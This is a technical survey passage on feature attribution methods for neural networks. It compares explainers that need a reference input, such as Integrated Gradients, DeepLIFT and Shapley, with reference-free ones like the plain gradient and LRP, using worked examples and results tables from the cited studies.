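# Explanation Methods That Need a Reference Input: Where They Apply, and Whether Their Results Hold for Methods That Need None

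## Feature attribution and the role of the reference input

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a trained machine-learning model. An attribution gives each input feature a number that measures how much the feature mattered to the output, and any procedure that produces such an explanation is called an explainer. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a question or the columns of a patient's record. A doctor can use an attribution to find the part of a retinal image that led to a network's diagnosis. An engineer can use one to discover that a network relies on an irrelevant feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) reports that a network for sorting questions by type associated the name "Charles" with yes-or-no questions.

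Many explanation methods are reference-based, meaning they compare the input with a second input, the reference, which much of the literature calls the "baseline". Someone has to choose the reference, which might be a black image or the average patient. Other methods are reference-free, meaning they need only the model and the input. The plain gradient is the oldest of these. Reference-free methods may still make a comparison implicitly. Research on the internals of language models also uses methods that need a reference, which is often a second prompt.

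### Notation and a running example

We write f for the model, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for the input being explained, x′ for the reference input, and φᵢ for the attribution of feature i. For a multiclass classifier, f is the model's score for one class.

Sundararajan and colleagues include the reference in their definition of an attribution, which is a vector of contributions "relative to a baseline input". They reason that people assign blame by counterfactual, considering what would have happened without the cause. This comparison is difficult for a neural network because its set of inputs is fixed, and removing one requires retraining. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the usual solution is to simulate a feature's absence by setting it to its value in the reference.

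The same paper contains a small example that is worth carrying through every definition below. A linear model predicts a person's total capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂

The person puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, so x = (100,000, 1,000) and the model predicts 105,000 + 10,000 = 115,000 dollars. Which investment mattered more?

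### Explainers that need a reference

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, starts from the gradient, which is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each derivative measures how fast the output rises as one feature rises and the others stay put. The method draws a straight line from x′ to x, takes the gradient at every point along it, averages, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

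φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. In the capital model, the derivatives are 1.05 and 10 everywhere, so the attributions are 105,000 and 10,000 when the reference is (0, 0).

These two numbers add up to the whole prediction, and not by luck. Integrated Gradients has the property of completeness:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

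Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slope along a path gives the total rise. It also provides a practical check, because if the attributions don't sum to the difference between the outputs for the input and the reference, the approximation used too few points. Since the attributions divide up this difference, one can read them as shares of the output itself only when f(x′) is close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore advise a reference with a near-zero score, and they add that it should also carry no signal. A picture of a microscope with a few imperceptible changes may score zero for "elephant", but its content would still affect the attributions. For image networks they use a black image, and for text networks a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation, although no actual sentence has that form.

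DeepLIFT reaches a similar result in a single backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, first run the reference through the network and record the activation of every neuron. They then run x and note how far each activation has moved. Every connection gets a multiplier, the finite-difference counterpart of a derivative. For a linear step the multiplier is simply the weight. For a nonlinear step with one input z and one output y, the "Rescale rule" sets it to the ratio of the two movements:

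m = Δy / Δz = (y − y′) / (z − z′)

Multipliers chain backwards through the layers as derivatives do, and the attribution of feature i is its total multiplier times xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The attributions again sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property Shrikumar and colleagues call "summation-to-delta". In the capital model, the multipliers are the two weights, and a reference of (0, 0) gives attributions of 105,000 and 10,000, as before. To choose a reference, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they used the blank background. For DNA sequences, they used either the expected background frequencies of the four letters or an average over shuffled copies of the sequence.

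A third approach borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define a version they call Baseline Shapley. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's output when the features in S have their values from x and all others have their values from x′. Then

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

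The weights correspond to switching the features from their reference values to their real values one at a time, in random order. The attribution φᵢ is the average change in the output when feature i switches, taken over all orders. Completeness also holds here and is called efficiency. In a linear model the order makes no difference, so with (0, 0) as the reference, the two investments again receive 105,000 and 10,000. The drawback is the amount of computation, since an exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2ⁿ sets of features.

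Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP compares the input with a whole distribution of inputs rather than a single reference. It defines v(S) as the expected output over the data, given the values of the features in S, so the attributions sum to f(x) minus the average prediction. Computing that conditional expectation is hard, and a common shortcut treats the features as independent, which amounts to averaging Baseline Shapley over references drawn from the data. The shortcut changes the results. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features. The conditional version still gave those seven non-zero attributions, whereas Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

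Occlusion is the simplest of the group. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image and watched the classifier's output. Feature by feature, the formula is

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with a reference value, often a grey patch or a zero. In this example, removing the first investment lowers the predicted capital by 105,000 dollars, and removing the second lowers it by 10,000. These two effects add up to the difference between the predictions for the actual input and the reference, but occlusion does not guarantee this property, called completeness.

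### Explainers that run on the model and the input alone

The plain gradient leaves out both the path and the multiplication:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at x

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the gradient to image classifiers, using the size of each derivative and ignoring its sign. They justified this by analogy with a linear model, where each pixel's weight indicates its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near x it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the gradient. Large values mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. For the capital model, the gradient is (1.05, 10).

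Gradients of deep networks tend to be noisy, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, showed that a derivative can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to average the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + noise)

Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than about 50 copies improved them little. The user has to choose the noise level and the number of copies, but neither is a reference. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so averaging leaves (1.05, 10) unchanged.

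Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input requires no reference from the user, yet for the capital model it gives 105,000 and 10,000, exactly the result of Integrated Gradients from a reference of zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, already described this product as approximating how much the output changes when the input is set to zero.

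Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) shares out the output itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, assign the output neuron a relevance equal to f(x) and pass it back layer by layer. A neuron k with relevance Rₖ gives each neuron i that feeds it a share in proportion to what i contributed:

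Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here a is a neuron's activation and w is the weight of the connection. The relevance of neuron i is the sum of the shares it receives, and at the input layer these sums are the attributions. LRP requires the total relevance to be the same in every layer, so the attributions sum to f(x) rather than to a difference between two outputs. The paper presents LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy, including this one. Later variants add a small term to keep the denominator away from zero. The capital model has one step, which splits 115,000 into 105,000 and 10,000.

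Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works only on networks with convolutional layers, in which each channel k produces a grid of activations Aᵏ that keeps the spatial layout of the image. The method averages the gradient of the class score over all Z positions of a channel to get a weight for it, adds up the grids with those weights, and discards whatever is negative:

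αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes, which highlights the cat when the class is "cat" and the dog when it is "dog". The method scores regions, not single features, and it can't be applied to the capital model, which has no layer it could use.

### Two rankings of the same two investments

The table collects the results for the capital model. Its last row uses a different reference, explained below.

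| Explainer | Reference supplied | First investment | Second investment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | none | 1.05 | 10 | not meaningful |
| Gradient × input, LRP | none | 105,000 | 10,000 | 115,000 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Baseline Shapley, occlusion | (0, 0) | 105,000 | 10,000 | 115,000 |
| The same four | (60,000, 3,000) | 42,000 | −20,000 | 22,000 |

The gradient is almost ten times larger for the second investment than for the first, while Integrated Gradients from zero attributes over ten times more to the first than to the second. (The original paper misprints the second contribution as 1,000, but its total of 115,000 requires 10,000.) Both rankings are correct. One more dollar in the second investment brings ten dollars, against 1.05 from the first, and without the first investment the person would have 105,000 dollars less. Ancona and colleagues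 use the gradient to answer "Where should one invest in order to generate more capital?" and the contributions to explain how the money already invested produced the final sum. The first question can be answered without knowing how much the person has invested. The second makes sense only once an alternative is specified, which here is having invested nothing.

The two answers also have different units, since the gradient is a rate, in dollars of capital per dollar invested, and a contribution is an amount in dollars. If the second investment were recorded in thousands of dollars, its gradient would rise from 10 to 10,000, while its contribution would stay at 10,000 dollars. This difference matters little for pixels, which all use the same scale, but a good deal for a table that mixes ages with blood pressures.

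Ancona and colleagues call the first kind local attribution, which describes how the output responds to very small changes around x. They call the second kind global attribution, which describes the effect of a feature compared with a reference. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, use the terms the other way round. They call the coefficients of a linear model "global" because they hold for every input, and the products of coefficient and value "local" because they belong to one input. Both usages are reasonable, but that of Ancona and colleagues is more useful here because it separates attributions by whether they use a reference.

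A global attribution also changes when the point of comparison does. Suppose the average investor puts 60,000 dollars into the first investment and 3,000 into the second. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from the average. The first investment therefore gets 1.05 × 40,000 = 42,000 dollars, and the second gets 10 × (−2,000) = −20,000. These sum to 22,000, the difference between this person's 115,000 and the 93,000 predicted for the average investor. With the same model and input, the second investment's attribution is 10,000 dollars when compared with investing nothing but −20,000 when compared with the average.

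### When the model is not linear

The capital model is easy to explain because it is linear. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient × input, LRP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion give the same results on any linear model, provided that the methods that take a reference use zero. They also found that the methods nearly agreed on a shallow network that classified film reviews and behaved almost linearly. In a linear model, a single multiplication also converts the gradient into the contribution. In nonlinear models, the methods can disagree, and a single multiplication may not give the contribution.

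Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-variable function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, and so is gradient × input. Researchers call this flattening saturation. It is common in image classifiers, whose score for the right class tends to level off well before the image reaches full brightness. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from the reference x′ = 0 to x = 2. The slope is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the other half, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full rise in output. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the gradient's zero violates an axiom that if x and x′ differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. However, the axiom refers to x′, which the gradient does not use. The gradient does fail here as a measure of contribution,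 but it is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because a small change to x at 2 does not change the output.

Methods that use the same reference can still give different attributions. Suppose f returns the smaller of two numbers, the input is x = (1, 3) and the reference is x′ = (0, 0), so the output rises by 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the path from x′ to x. Baseline Shapley gives each feature one half, because it averages over both orders of switching the features from their reference values, and the whole rise comes from whichever is switched last. Occlusion gives each feature 1, because setting either to zero removes the whole rise, so its attributions sum to twice the actual change. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed one of these methods, concede that a preference between the first two results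 is "somewhat subjective".

The general reason for such disagreements is that one number per feature is too little to record how features work together, so each method keeps only part of that information. Completeness requires the attributions of all features to sum to the drop in output when every feature is set to its reference value. A stronger property would require the same of every group of features. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for the methods they compared, this stronger property holds only if the model is linear.

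The choice of reference also matters more when features interact. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the example of the product f = x₁x₂ at x = (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients attributes 1/2 to each factor. With (1, 0), it attributes 0 to the first factor and 1 to the second, because only the second has changed. Sarpong and Commey say that both results are valid for the comparisons they make.

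### What the requirement leaves open

In the capital model, zero dollars is a natural reference because it means having nothing. Most data have no such obvious reference. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes a medical model with blood sugar among its features. A blood sugar of zero is fatal, so zero is a poor stand-in for a missing measurement. An all-zero reference would also give blood sugar an attribution of zero for a patient who really had that reading, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ would be zero. This raises the question of how many predictions these explainers cannot be used on because no sensible reference exists.

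It is also unclear which methods need no reference input. Shrikumar and colleagues hold that the pure gradient uses no reference, and they consider this a weakness. Sarpong and Commey maintain that every additive method has a reference, even if the user never sees it. The figures for gradient × input and LRP in the capital model give some reason to suspect that these methods implicitly use a reference of zero.

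Local and global attributions measure different things, so a single score for comparing them may favour a method largely because it measures the same thing as the test. For example, a test that sets features to zero in ranked order would favour the ranking with the first investment on top, because both rely on a comparison with zero. This leaves open what kind of test would give a result that does not depend on that choice.

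## Methods that hide a reference in their formula

In the capital model, gradient × input and LRP gave the same numbers as Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero, although neither was given a reference. A method can therefore compare the input with a reference that the user didn't choose, and there are three cases to distinguish.

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Baseline Shapley and occlusion take the reference x′ as an explicit input. Many software packages set it to zero by default, as Sarpong and Commey note, but the user can see and change it. Other methods have an implicit reference, a comparison point that is part of the formula. In gradient × input, the factor xᵢ is equivalent to xᵢ − 0, so the reference is zero, though the user may never learn this. The plain gradient is the obvious candidate for a method with no reference, explicit or implicit.

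### When the hidden reference is zero

Ancona and colleagues remark that one can read both gradient × input and LRP as using a reference of zero, and their proofs show when this reading is exact. Each neuron in a network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, called the bias, to get a number z. It then outputs σ(z), where σ is the activation function, for example the ReLU, max(0, z). To compute the gradient for an input feature, one multiplies the weights and the neurons' slopes σ′(z) along each path from the feature to the output, then adds up the products. Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT and ε-LRP, the variant of LRP with a small stabilising term in the denominator, follow the same procedure but replace the slope with another factor.

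| Method | Factor at each neuron | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | σ′(z) | xᵢ |
| ε-LRP | σ(z) / z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT | (σ(z) − σ(z′)) / (z − z′) | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |

Here z′ is the value of z when the network runs on the reference input. The LRP factor is the DeepLIFT factor with z′ and σ(z′) set to zero, so LRP amounts to DeepLIFT with a reference value of zero at every neuron.

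If all the activation functions are ReLUs, ε-LRP equals gradient × input, because σ(z)/z is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, the same as the ReLU's slope. ε-LRP also equals DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference if the network has no biases and σ(0) = 0, as for the ReLU and tanh, because an all-zero input then leaves every neuron at zero.

LRP can break down when an activation function does not output zero at zero. The sigmoid function, for example, outputs ½ at z = 0. At z = 0.01 its slope is about 0.25, but the ratio σ(z)/z, which LRP uses in place of the slope, is about 50. On networks with sigmoid activations, Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP concentrated its attributions on a few features and produced no meaningful maps. They suspect that these large ratios are the cause.

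The link to Integrated Gradients is similar. Ancona and colleagues had shown that gradient × input equals Integrated Gradients from zero on linear models. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, extended this to a large class of nonlinear ones. Their condition is that multiplying the input by any α ≥ 0 multiplies the output by the same number:

f(αx) = α f(x)

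Networks built from ReLUs and the usual kinds of pooling satisfy f(αx) = αf(x) for α > 0, as long as they have no biases. The gradient is then the same at every point αx on the straight line from zero to x, so the average gradient along the path equals the gradient at x, and Integrated Gradients reduces to xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. If the output grows as αᵏ instead, Integrated Gradients is 1/k times gradient × input. For example, the product x₁x₂ has k = 2, so at (1, 1) gradient × input gives each factor 1, and Integrated Gradients from zero gives each ½. Hesse and colleagues removed the biases from existing networks so that they could compute Integrated Gradients with a single gradient evaluation, and they report that accuracy suffered surprisingly little.

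Most networks do have biases, and for them gradient × input still compares the input with zero, but only approximately. For example, a single neuron that outputs max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 5) has an output of 5 and a gradient of (1, 2) at the input (6, 2). Gradient × input therefore gives (6, 4), which adds up to 10. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives (3, 2), which adds up to 5, because the neuron is off for the first half of the path. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, describe gradient × input as Integrated Gradients with a single step. That step applies the slope at the input to the whole path from zero, including the half where this neuron is off.

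Sarpong and Commey hold that ε-LRP equals gradient × input only in networks without biases, while the proof by Ancona and colleagues has no such condition. They differ because they describe different rules. Ancona and colleagues include the bias in the denominator, which for the same neuron is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. Their rule gives 5 × 6/5 = 6 and 5 × 4/5 = 4, the same as gradient × input. Without the bias, the denominator is 10 and the rule gives 5 × 6/10 = 3 and 5 × 4/10 = 2.

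### Shifting the input to expose a reference

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, devised a test that can reveal a hidden reference without any algebra on the method's formula. They add the same constant m to every input and adjust the biases of the first layer to cancel it, much as one might convert a model from Celsius to Kelvin. If a neuron computed w·x + b₁ before, it now receives x + m and has the bias

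b₂ = b₁ − w·m

All activations, the output and the gradient stay the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanation should too, a requirement they call input invariance.

A model with one feature shows the effect. Let f₁(x) = 2x, with x = 3. If we add 1 to the input, so that z = x + 1 = 4, the matching model is f₂(z) = 2z − 2. Both models output 6.

| Explainer | f₁ at x = 3 | f₂ at z = 4 |
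|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference 0 in both | 6 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference 0 and then 1 | 6 | 6 |

The 8 is arithmetically correct. In the new coding, zero stands for what used to be x = −1, where the output is −2, and the output does rise by 8 from there to 6. A user of Integrated Gradients can correct for this change by moving the reference to 1, but gradient × input has no reference setting to adjust.

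Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3 per cent accuracy. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1 in the original version and from −1 to 0 in the shifted one. The plain gradient produced identical maps for the two networks, but gradient × input did not. The digits are white strokes on a black background. Black pixels have the value 0 in the original coding, so gradient × input assigns them zero attribution regardless of how the network uses them. After the shift, fully white pixels have the value 0 and receive zero attribution instead.

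The Integrated Gradients maps also changed when the reference was zero, but not when it was a black image. Black was defined as the lowest pixel value in the data after the shift, so this reference shifted with the pixels. SmoothGrad passed or failed together with the method whose maps it averaged.

They then shifted the data by a checkerboard image instead of a single number. After this shift, a uniformly black picture no longer corresponded to the old black picture, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps of gradient × input and of Integrated Gradients with every reference they tried. Finally, they derived a shift from a hand-drawn cat, limited to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible, and the maps meant to explain the digit showed a cat.

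Kindermans and colleagues conclude that such methods are unreliable. Sarpong and Commey are more lenient. They count dependence on a reference as a failure only if researchers leave the reference unstated or present one attribution as the canonical one. Their view seems right for Integrated Gradients, since adding the checkerboard to the black reference would restore the original maps exactly. It defends gradient × input less well, because users of that method can change the reference only by recoding their data and may not know they are using one.

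If a map changes under the test, the method uses a reference that stayed fixed when the data moved, but an unchanged map proves little, as the black image shows. The test also covers only where the zero lies, not the units. Doubling every input value and halving the first-layer weights to compensate halves the plain gradient but leaves gradient × input unchanged. Of these two choices, the plain gradient depends only on the unit, gradient × input depends only on the zero, and Integrated Gradients depends on neither, provided that the user converts the reference along with the data.

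Shifting the input also can't reveal a reference deeper in the network. Grad-CAM uses the activations of a late layer, which the adjusted biases leave unchanged, so it passes the test automatically. But it multiplies those activations by averaged gradients, so an activation of zero serves as a reference, just as a pixel of zero does in gradient × input. Cui and Fan make this point about ODAM, a related method for networks that locate objects in images. Its hidden reference is a grid of all-zero activations, and one cannot identify a unique input image that would produce this grid, so users can't find out which image their input is being compared with.

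### Root points in Deep Taylor Decomposition

The choice among the many possible LRP rules was at first largely a matter of trial and error. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, supplied a theory for it, in which the reference reappears as the "root point". This is an input x̃ close to x at which the model's output is zero. They approximate the model by a straight-line (first-order Taylor) expansion around x̃, which gives

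φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

In the paper's example, a network classifies a photograph as "building". A good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged.

Finding the nearest root of a whole network takes a slow search that may not succeed. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand each neuron separately around its own root point. They can write down a root for a single neuron directly, and substituting it into the expansion gives a rule for passing relevance backwards, like those of LRP. The user picks a rule without seeing the root points used to derive it.

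The choice matters, as the neuron max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 5) at (6, 2) shows.

| Rule | Root point | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w²-rule: shares in proportion to squared weights | (5, 0) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| z⁺-rule: shares in proportion to positive contributions | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| ε-LRP with a negligible stabilising term | (0, 0) | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The w²-rule uses the root nearest to the input. Montavon and colleagues derive it for inputs that can take any value, and the z⁺-rule for inputs that are never negative, such as ReLU outputs. Both rules distribute the neuron's full output of 5 between the two features, but they rank the features in opposite orders.

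The third rule fits the theory badly. Montavon and colleagues require biases to be zero or negative, so that an all-zero input gives an output of zero and can serve as a root. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object that the gradient may also be zero there. This neuron is off at (0, 0), so its gradient there is zero, and a proper expansion around that point would assign zero to both features. The values 6 and 4 come from combining the root at zero with the slope at x.

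Sixt and Landgraf also found problems with the theory as a whole. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by (x − x̃), which is gradient × input with x̃ instead of zero as the reference. If the root points move with the input, the theory constrains them so little that a suitable choice can justify any explanation. The expansion is also valid only when the root point lies in the same linear region as x, the zone around x where the gradient of a ReLU network is constant. Sixt and Landgraf tested 1,000 random inputs on a small, untrained network, and for one of the rules only 38.7 per cent of the root points had the same gradient as the input. This disproves a general guarantee that root points lie in the right region, but it doesn't show how often they fall outside it in trained networks.

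Kindermans and colleagues included Deep Taylor Decomposition in their shift test. It failed with a root of zero but passed all three shifts with root points from PatternAttribution, which estimates them from how inputs and outputs vary together in the data, so the root points move when the data do. Izzo (2019), in *Explaining a prediction in some nonlinear models*, instead has the algorithm search for its own root. How to choose root points was still a research question in 2024, when it was the subject of *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers*.

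### Does every attribution have a reference?

Sarpong and Commey write that "every additive attribution method requires, implicitly or explicitly, a *reference point*". In their survey, they define an additive method as one that aims to make its attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). Their claim follows from this definition, which already includes the reference x′, but it is still an open question which methods fit the definition.

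The claim doesn't fit the plain gradient, which doesn't divide up a total. In the capital model the two derivatives sum to 11.05, which isn't a difference between two predictions. Sarpong and Commey include the plain gradient in their survey of additive methods, although they note in their tables that it lacks completeness. They also claim, more modestly, that every attribution method makes assumptions, since each depends on some choice of reference, path, perturbation, conservation rule or treatment of missing features. That can be true of a method that has no reference.

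Other methods, such as LRP in its original form and FullGrad, divide up f(x) itself. FullGrad does this by adding the contributions of the biases to gradient × input. Writing f(x) as f(x) − 0 does not give these methods a reference, because the zero is an output and a reference is an input. Montavon and colleagues mention an extreme case, a method that divides f(x) equally among all the pixels. This method is worthless as an explanation, but its attributions add up to the output, it uses no second input, and it would pass any shift test. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every method whose attributions add up to a total uses a reference.

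A defender of the claim could find a reference even for the equal split, but this would not show how the method arrived at its answer, because every possible answer has a matching reference. For the neuron above, the equal split is 2.5 and 2.5. Following the w² and z⁺ rows of the table, we can find a matching root at (3.5, 0.75), where x₁ + 2x₂ − 5 is zero. We could do the same for any other two numbers that sum to 5. Sixt and Landgraf found the same looseness in Deep Taylor Decomposition.

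Cui and Fan, who also propose scoring explanations by how closely they sum to their target, argue more generally that nobody can measure anything without a baseline. This argument doesn't rest on additivity. A car's speed, for instance, is measured relative to something stationary, such as the road. They also classify "the gradient method" as a special case of Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero. However, their formula for it, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, is gradient × input, so this part of their argument doesn't cover the plain gradient.

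Speed is itself a derivative. It depends on what we regard as stationary, but not on where we started measuring distance. A reference input corresponds to that starting point, so the analogy with speed doesn't imply that one is needed.

A better reason to think that the gradient involves a reference is that a derivative compares the output at x with outputs at nearby inputs. Montavon and colleagues make this explicit for the squared gradient by expanding the model around a point a tiny step away from x, in the direction in which the output falls fastest. If δ sets the size of the step, each feature receives δ(∂f/∂xᵢ)². In the capital model with δ = 0.001, this point differs from the actual investments by about one cent, and the attributions sum to about ten cents, leaving the other $114,999.90 of the prediction undistributed. A smaller δ shrinks the explained amount further but keeps the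 proportions between the features the same.

So the gradient compares the input with nearby points, but not with any particular one. Wherever the model is smooth, all sufficiently close points lead to the same derivatives, and when the data shift, these points shift too. The plain gradient is therefore reference-free in the sense that it involves no choice of reference that could change the attributions. However, it does not divide the 115,000 dollars between the two investments.

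## Why needing a reference narrows what can be explained

Unlike the plain gradient, methods such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can divide the 115,000 dollars between the two investments, but only after someone has supplied a reference. The argument that this requirement limits their use has four steps:

1. The explainer cannot run without a reference x′.
2. Its attributions explain how f(x) differs from f(x′), not f(x) alone.
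3. They therefore help only people whose question gives them a reason to compare x with that x′.
4. Some questions give no reason to compare x with any particular input.

If all four steps hold, these explainers have incomplete coverage. Coverage here means the share of the cases of interest in which one can apply an explainer with a reference that the question justifies. For most models, the first two steps follow from the formulas. The dispute is about whether some questions really justify no reference, and whether a default reference can be used when the question justifies none.

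### Four references for one temperature map

*Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) calls attribution without a reference "an ill-defined task", even for a linear model like the one for the two investments.

Mamalakis and colleagues' main example is a small neural network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of one year's surface temperatures. The maps come from 80 runs of a climate simulation, and the network has to predict the average over all the runs, ignoring the random weather of any single run. For the year 2022 in one run, it predicts 15.4°C. The researchers explained this prediction with four references.

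| Reference map | Output for the reference | Difference to explain | Where the attributions are largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | +15.4°C | between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

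The Himalayas are prominent when the reference is the nineteenth century but matter little when it is zero, while many areas in the deep tropics show the opposite pattern. Mamalakis and colleagues also compared Integrated Gradients with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. The two methods gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a reference, so for this network the choice of reference affected the maps far more than the choice of method did.

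### What happens when the user supplies zeros

A row of zeros is always available as a reference, and the method usually runs on it and produces attributions that add up as they should. But in the climate example, these attributions explain why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and the resulting map mostly reflects the heat stored in the tropics and subtropics. A scientist who wanted to know where the planet had warmed would get a correct answer to a different question, and nothing in the output would indicate this.

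Zero can also mean something other than absence. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a feature whose values 0, 1, 2 and 3 are codes for four categories. If 0 stands for "married", a zero reference compares every loan applicant with a married one. In physics, zeros may break a conservation law. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that predict physical fields, notes that replacing a sample with zeros changes its total mass, whereas replacing it with its own mean does not.

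A suitable reference is also hard to find for object detection. Cui and Fan study DETR, a network that returns boxes around the objects in an image, with a class score for each. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference that scores near zero. A black image often does so with an image classifier, but DETR still outputs boxes and class scores for it. Cui and Fan also consider it almost impossible to choose an output first, such as a box with all its coordinates at zero, and then find an input that produces it.

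They conclude that users should ignore the output when choosing a reference, and that any image will do if users read the attributions as explaining a difference. The explanation is then accurate, but it may not be the one the user wanted. For a box around a cat, the attributions for the bottom edge explain the distance between that edge and the one DETR predicts for a black image. Someone who wants to know why the box ends at the cat's paws has no obvious reason to care about that comparison.

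For some detectors, the method can't run even with zeros as the reference. Faster R-CNN and FCOS return a different number of boxes for different images, so a box in the photograph may have no counterpart in the output for the black image, which leaves no f(x′) to subtract. Cui and Fan list this as a limitation of Integrated Gradients and suggest explaining the output through the fixed set of features inside these networks instead. ODAM, which needs no reference from the user, already works on both detectors.

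### Fields without an obvious reference

Sometimes an all-zero input is a poor reference, but a better one exists. High-resolution manometry measures the pressure along a patient's oesophagus during swallowing. In several disorders the muscles contract weakly or not at all, so low pressure is a sign of disease. An all-zero recording therefore represents an extreme form of the illness rather than a neutral reference.

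In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) propose comparing each patient's recording with a healthy version of it. To produce the healthy version, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a recording into a short code and reconstructs the recording from that code. They then adjust the patient's code step by step until the classifier rates the reconstruction as normal with enough confidence, and use this reconstruction as the reference.

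They tested the idea on manometry, chest X-rays of collapsed lungs and brain scans of tumours. The score below, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a random pixel inside the region marked as diseased receives a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it. Random attributions would score 0.5 and a perfect map would score 1.

| Reference for Integrated Gradients | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
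|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Ones | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Blurred input | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Uniform noise | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Average over 50 training samples | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Generated normal version | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
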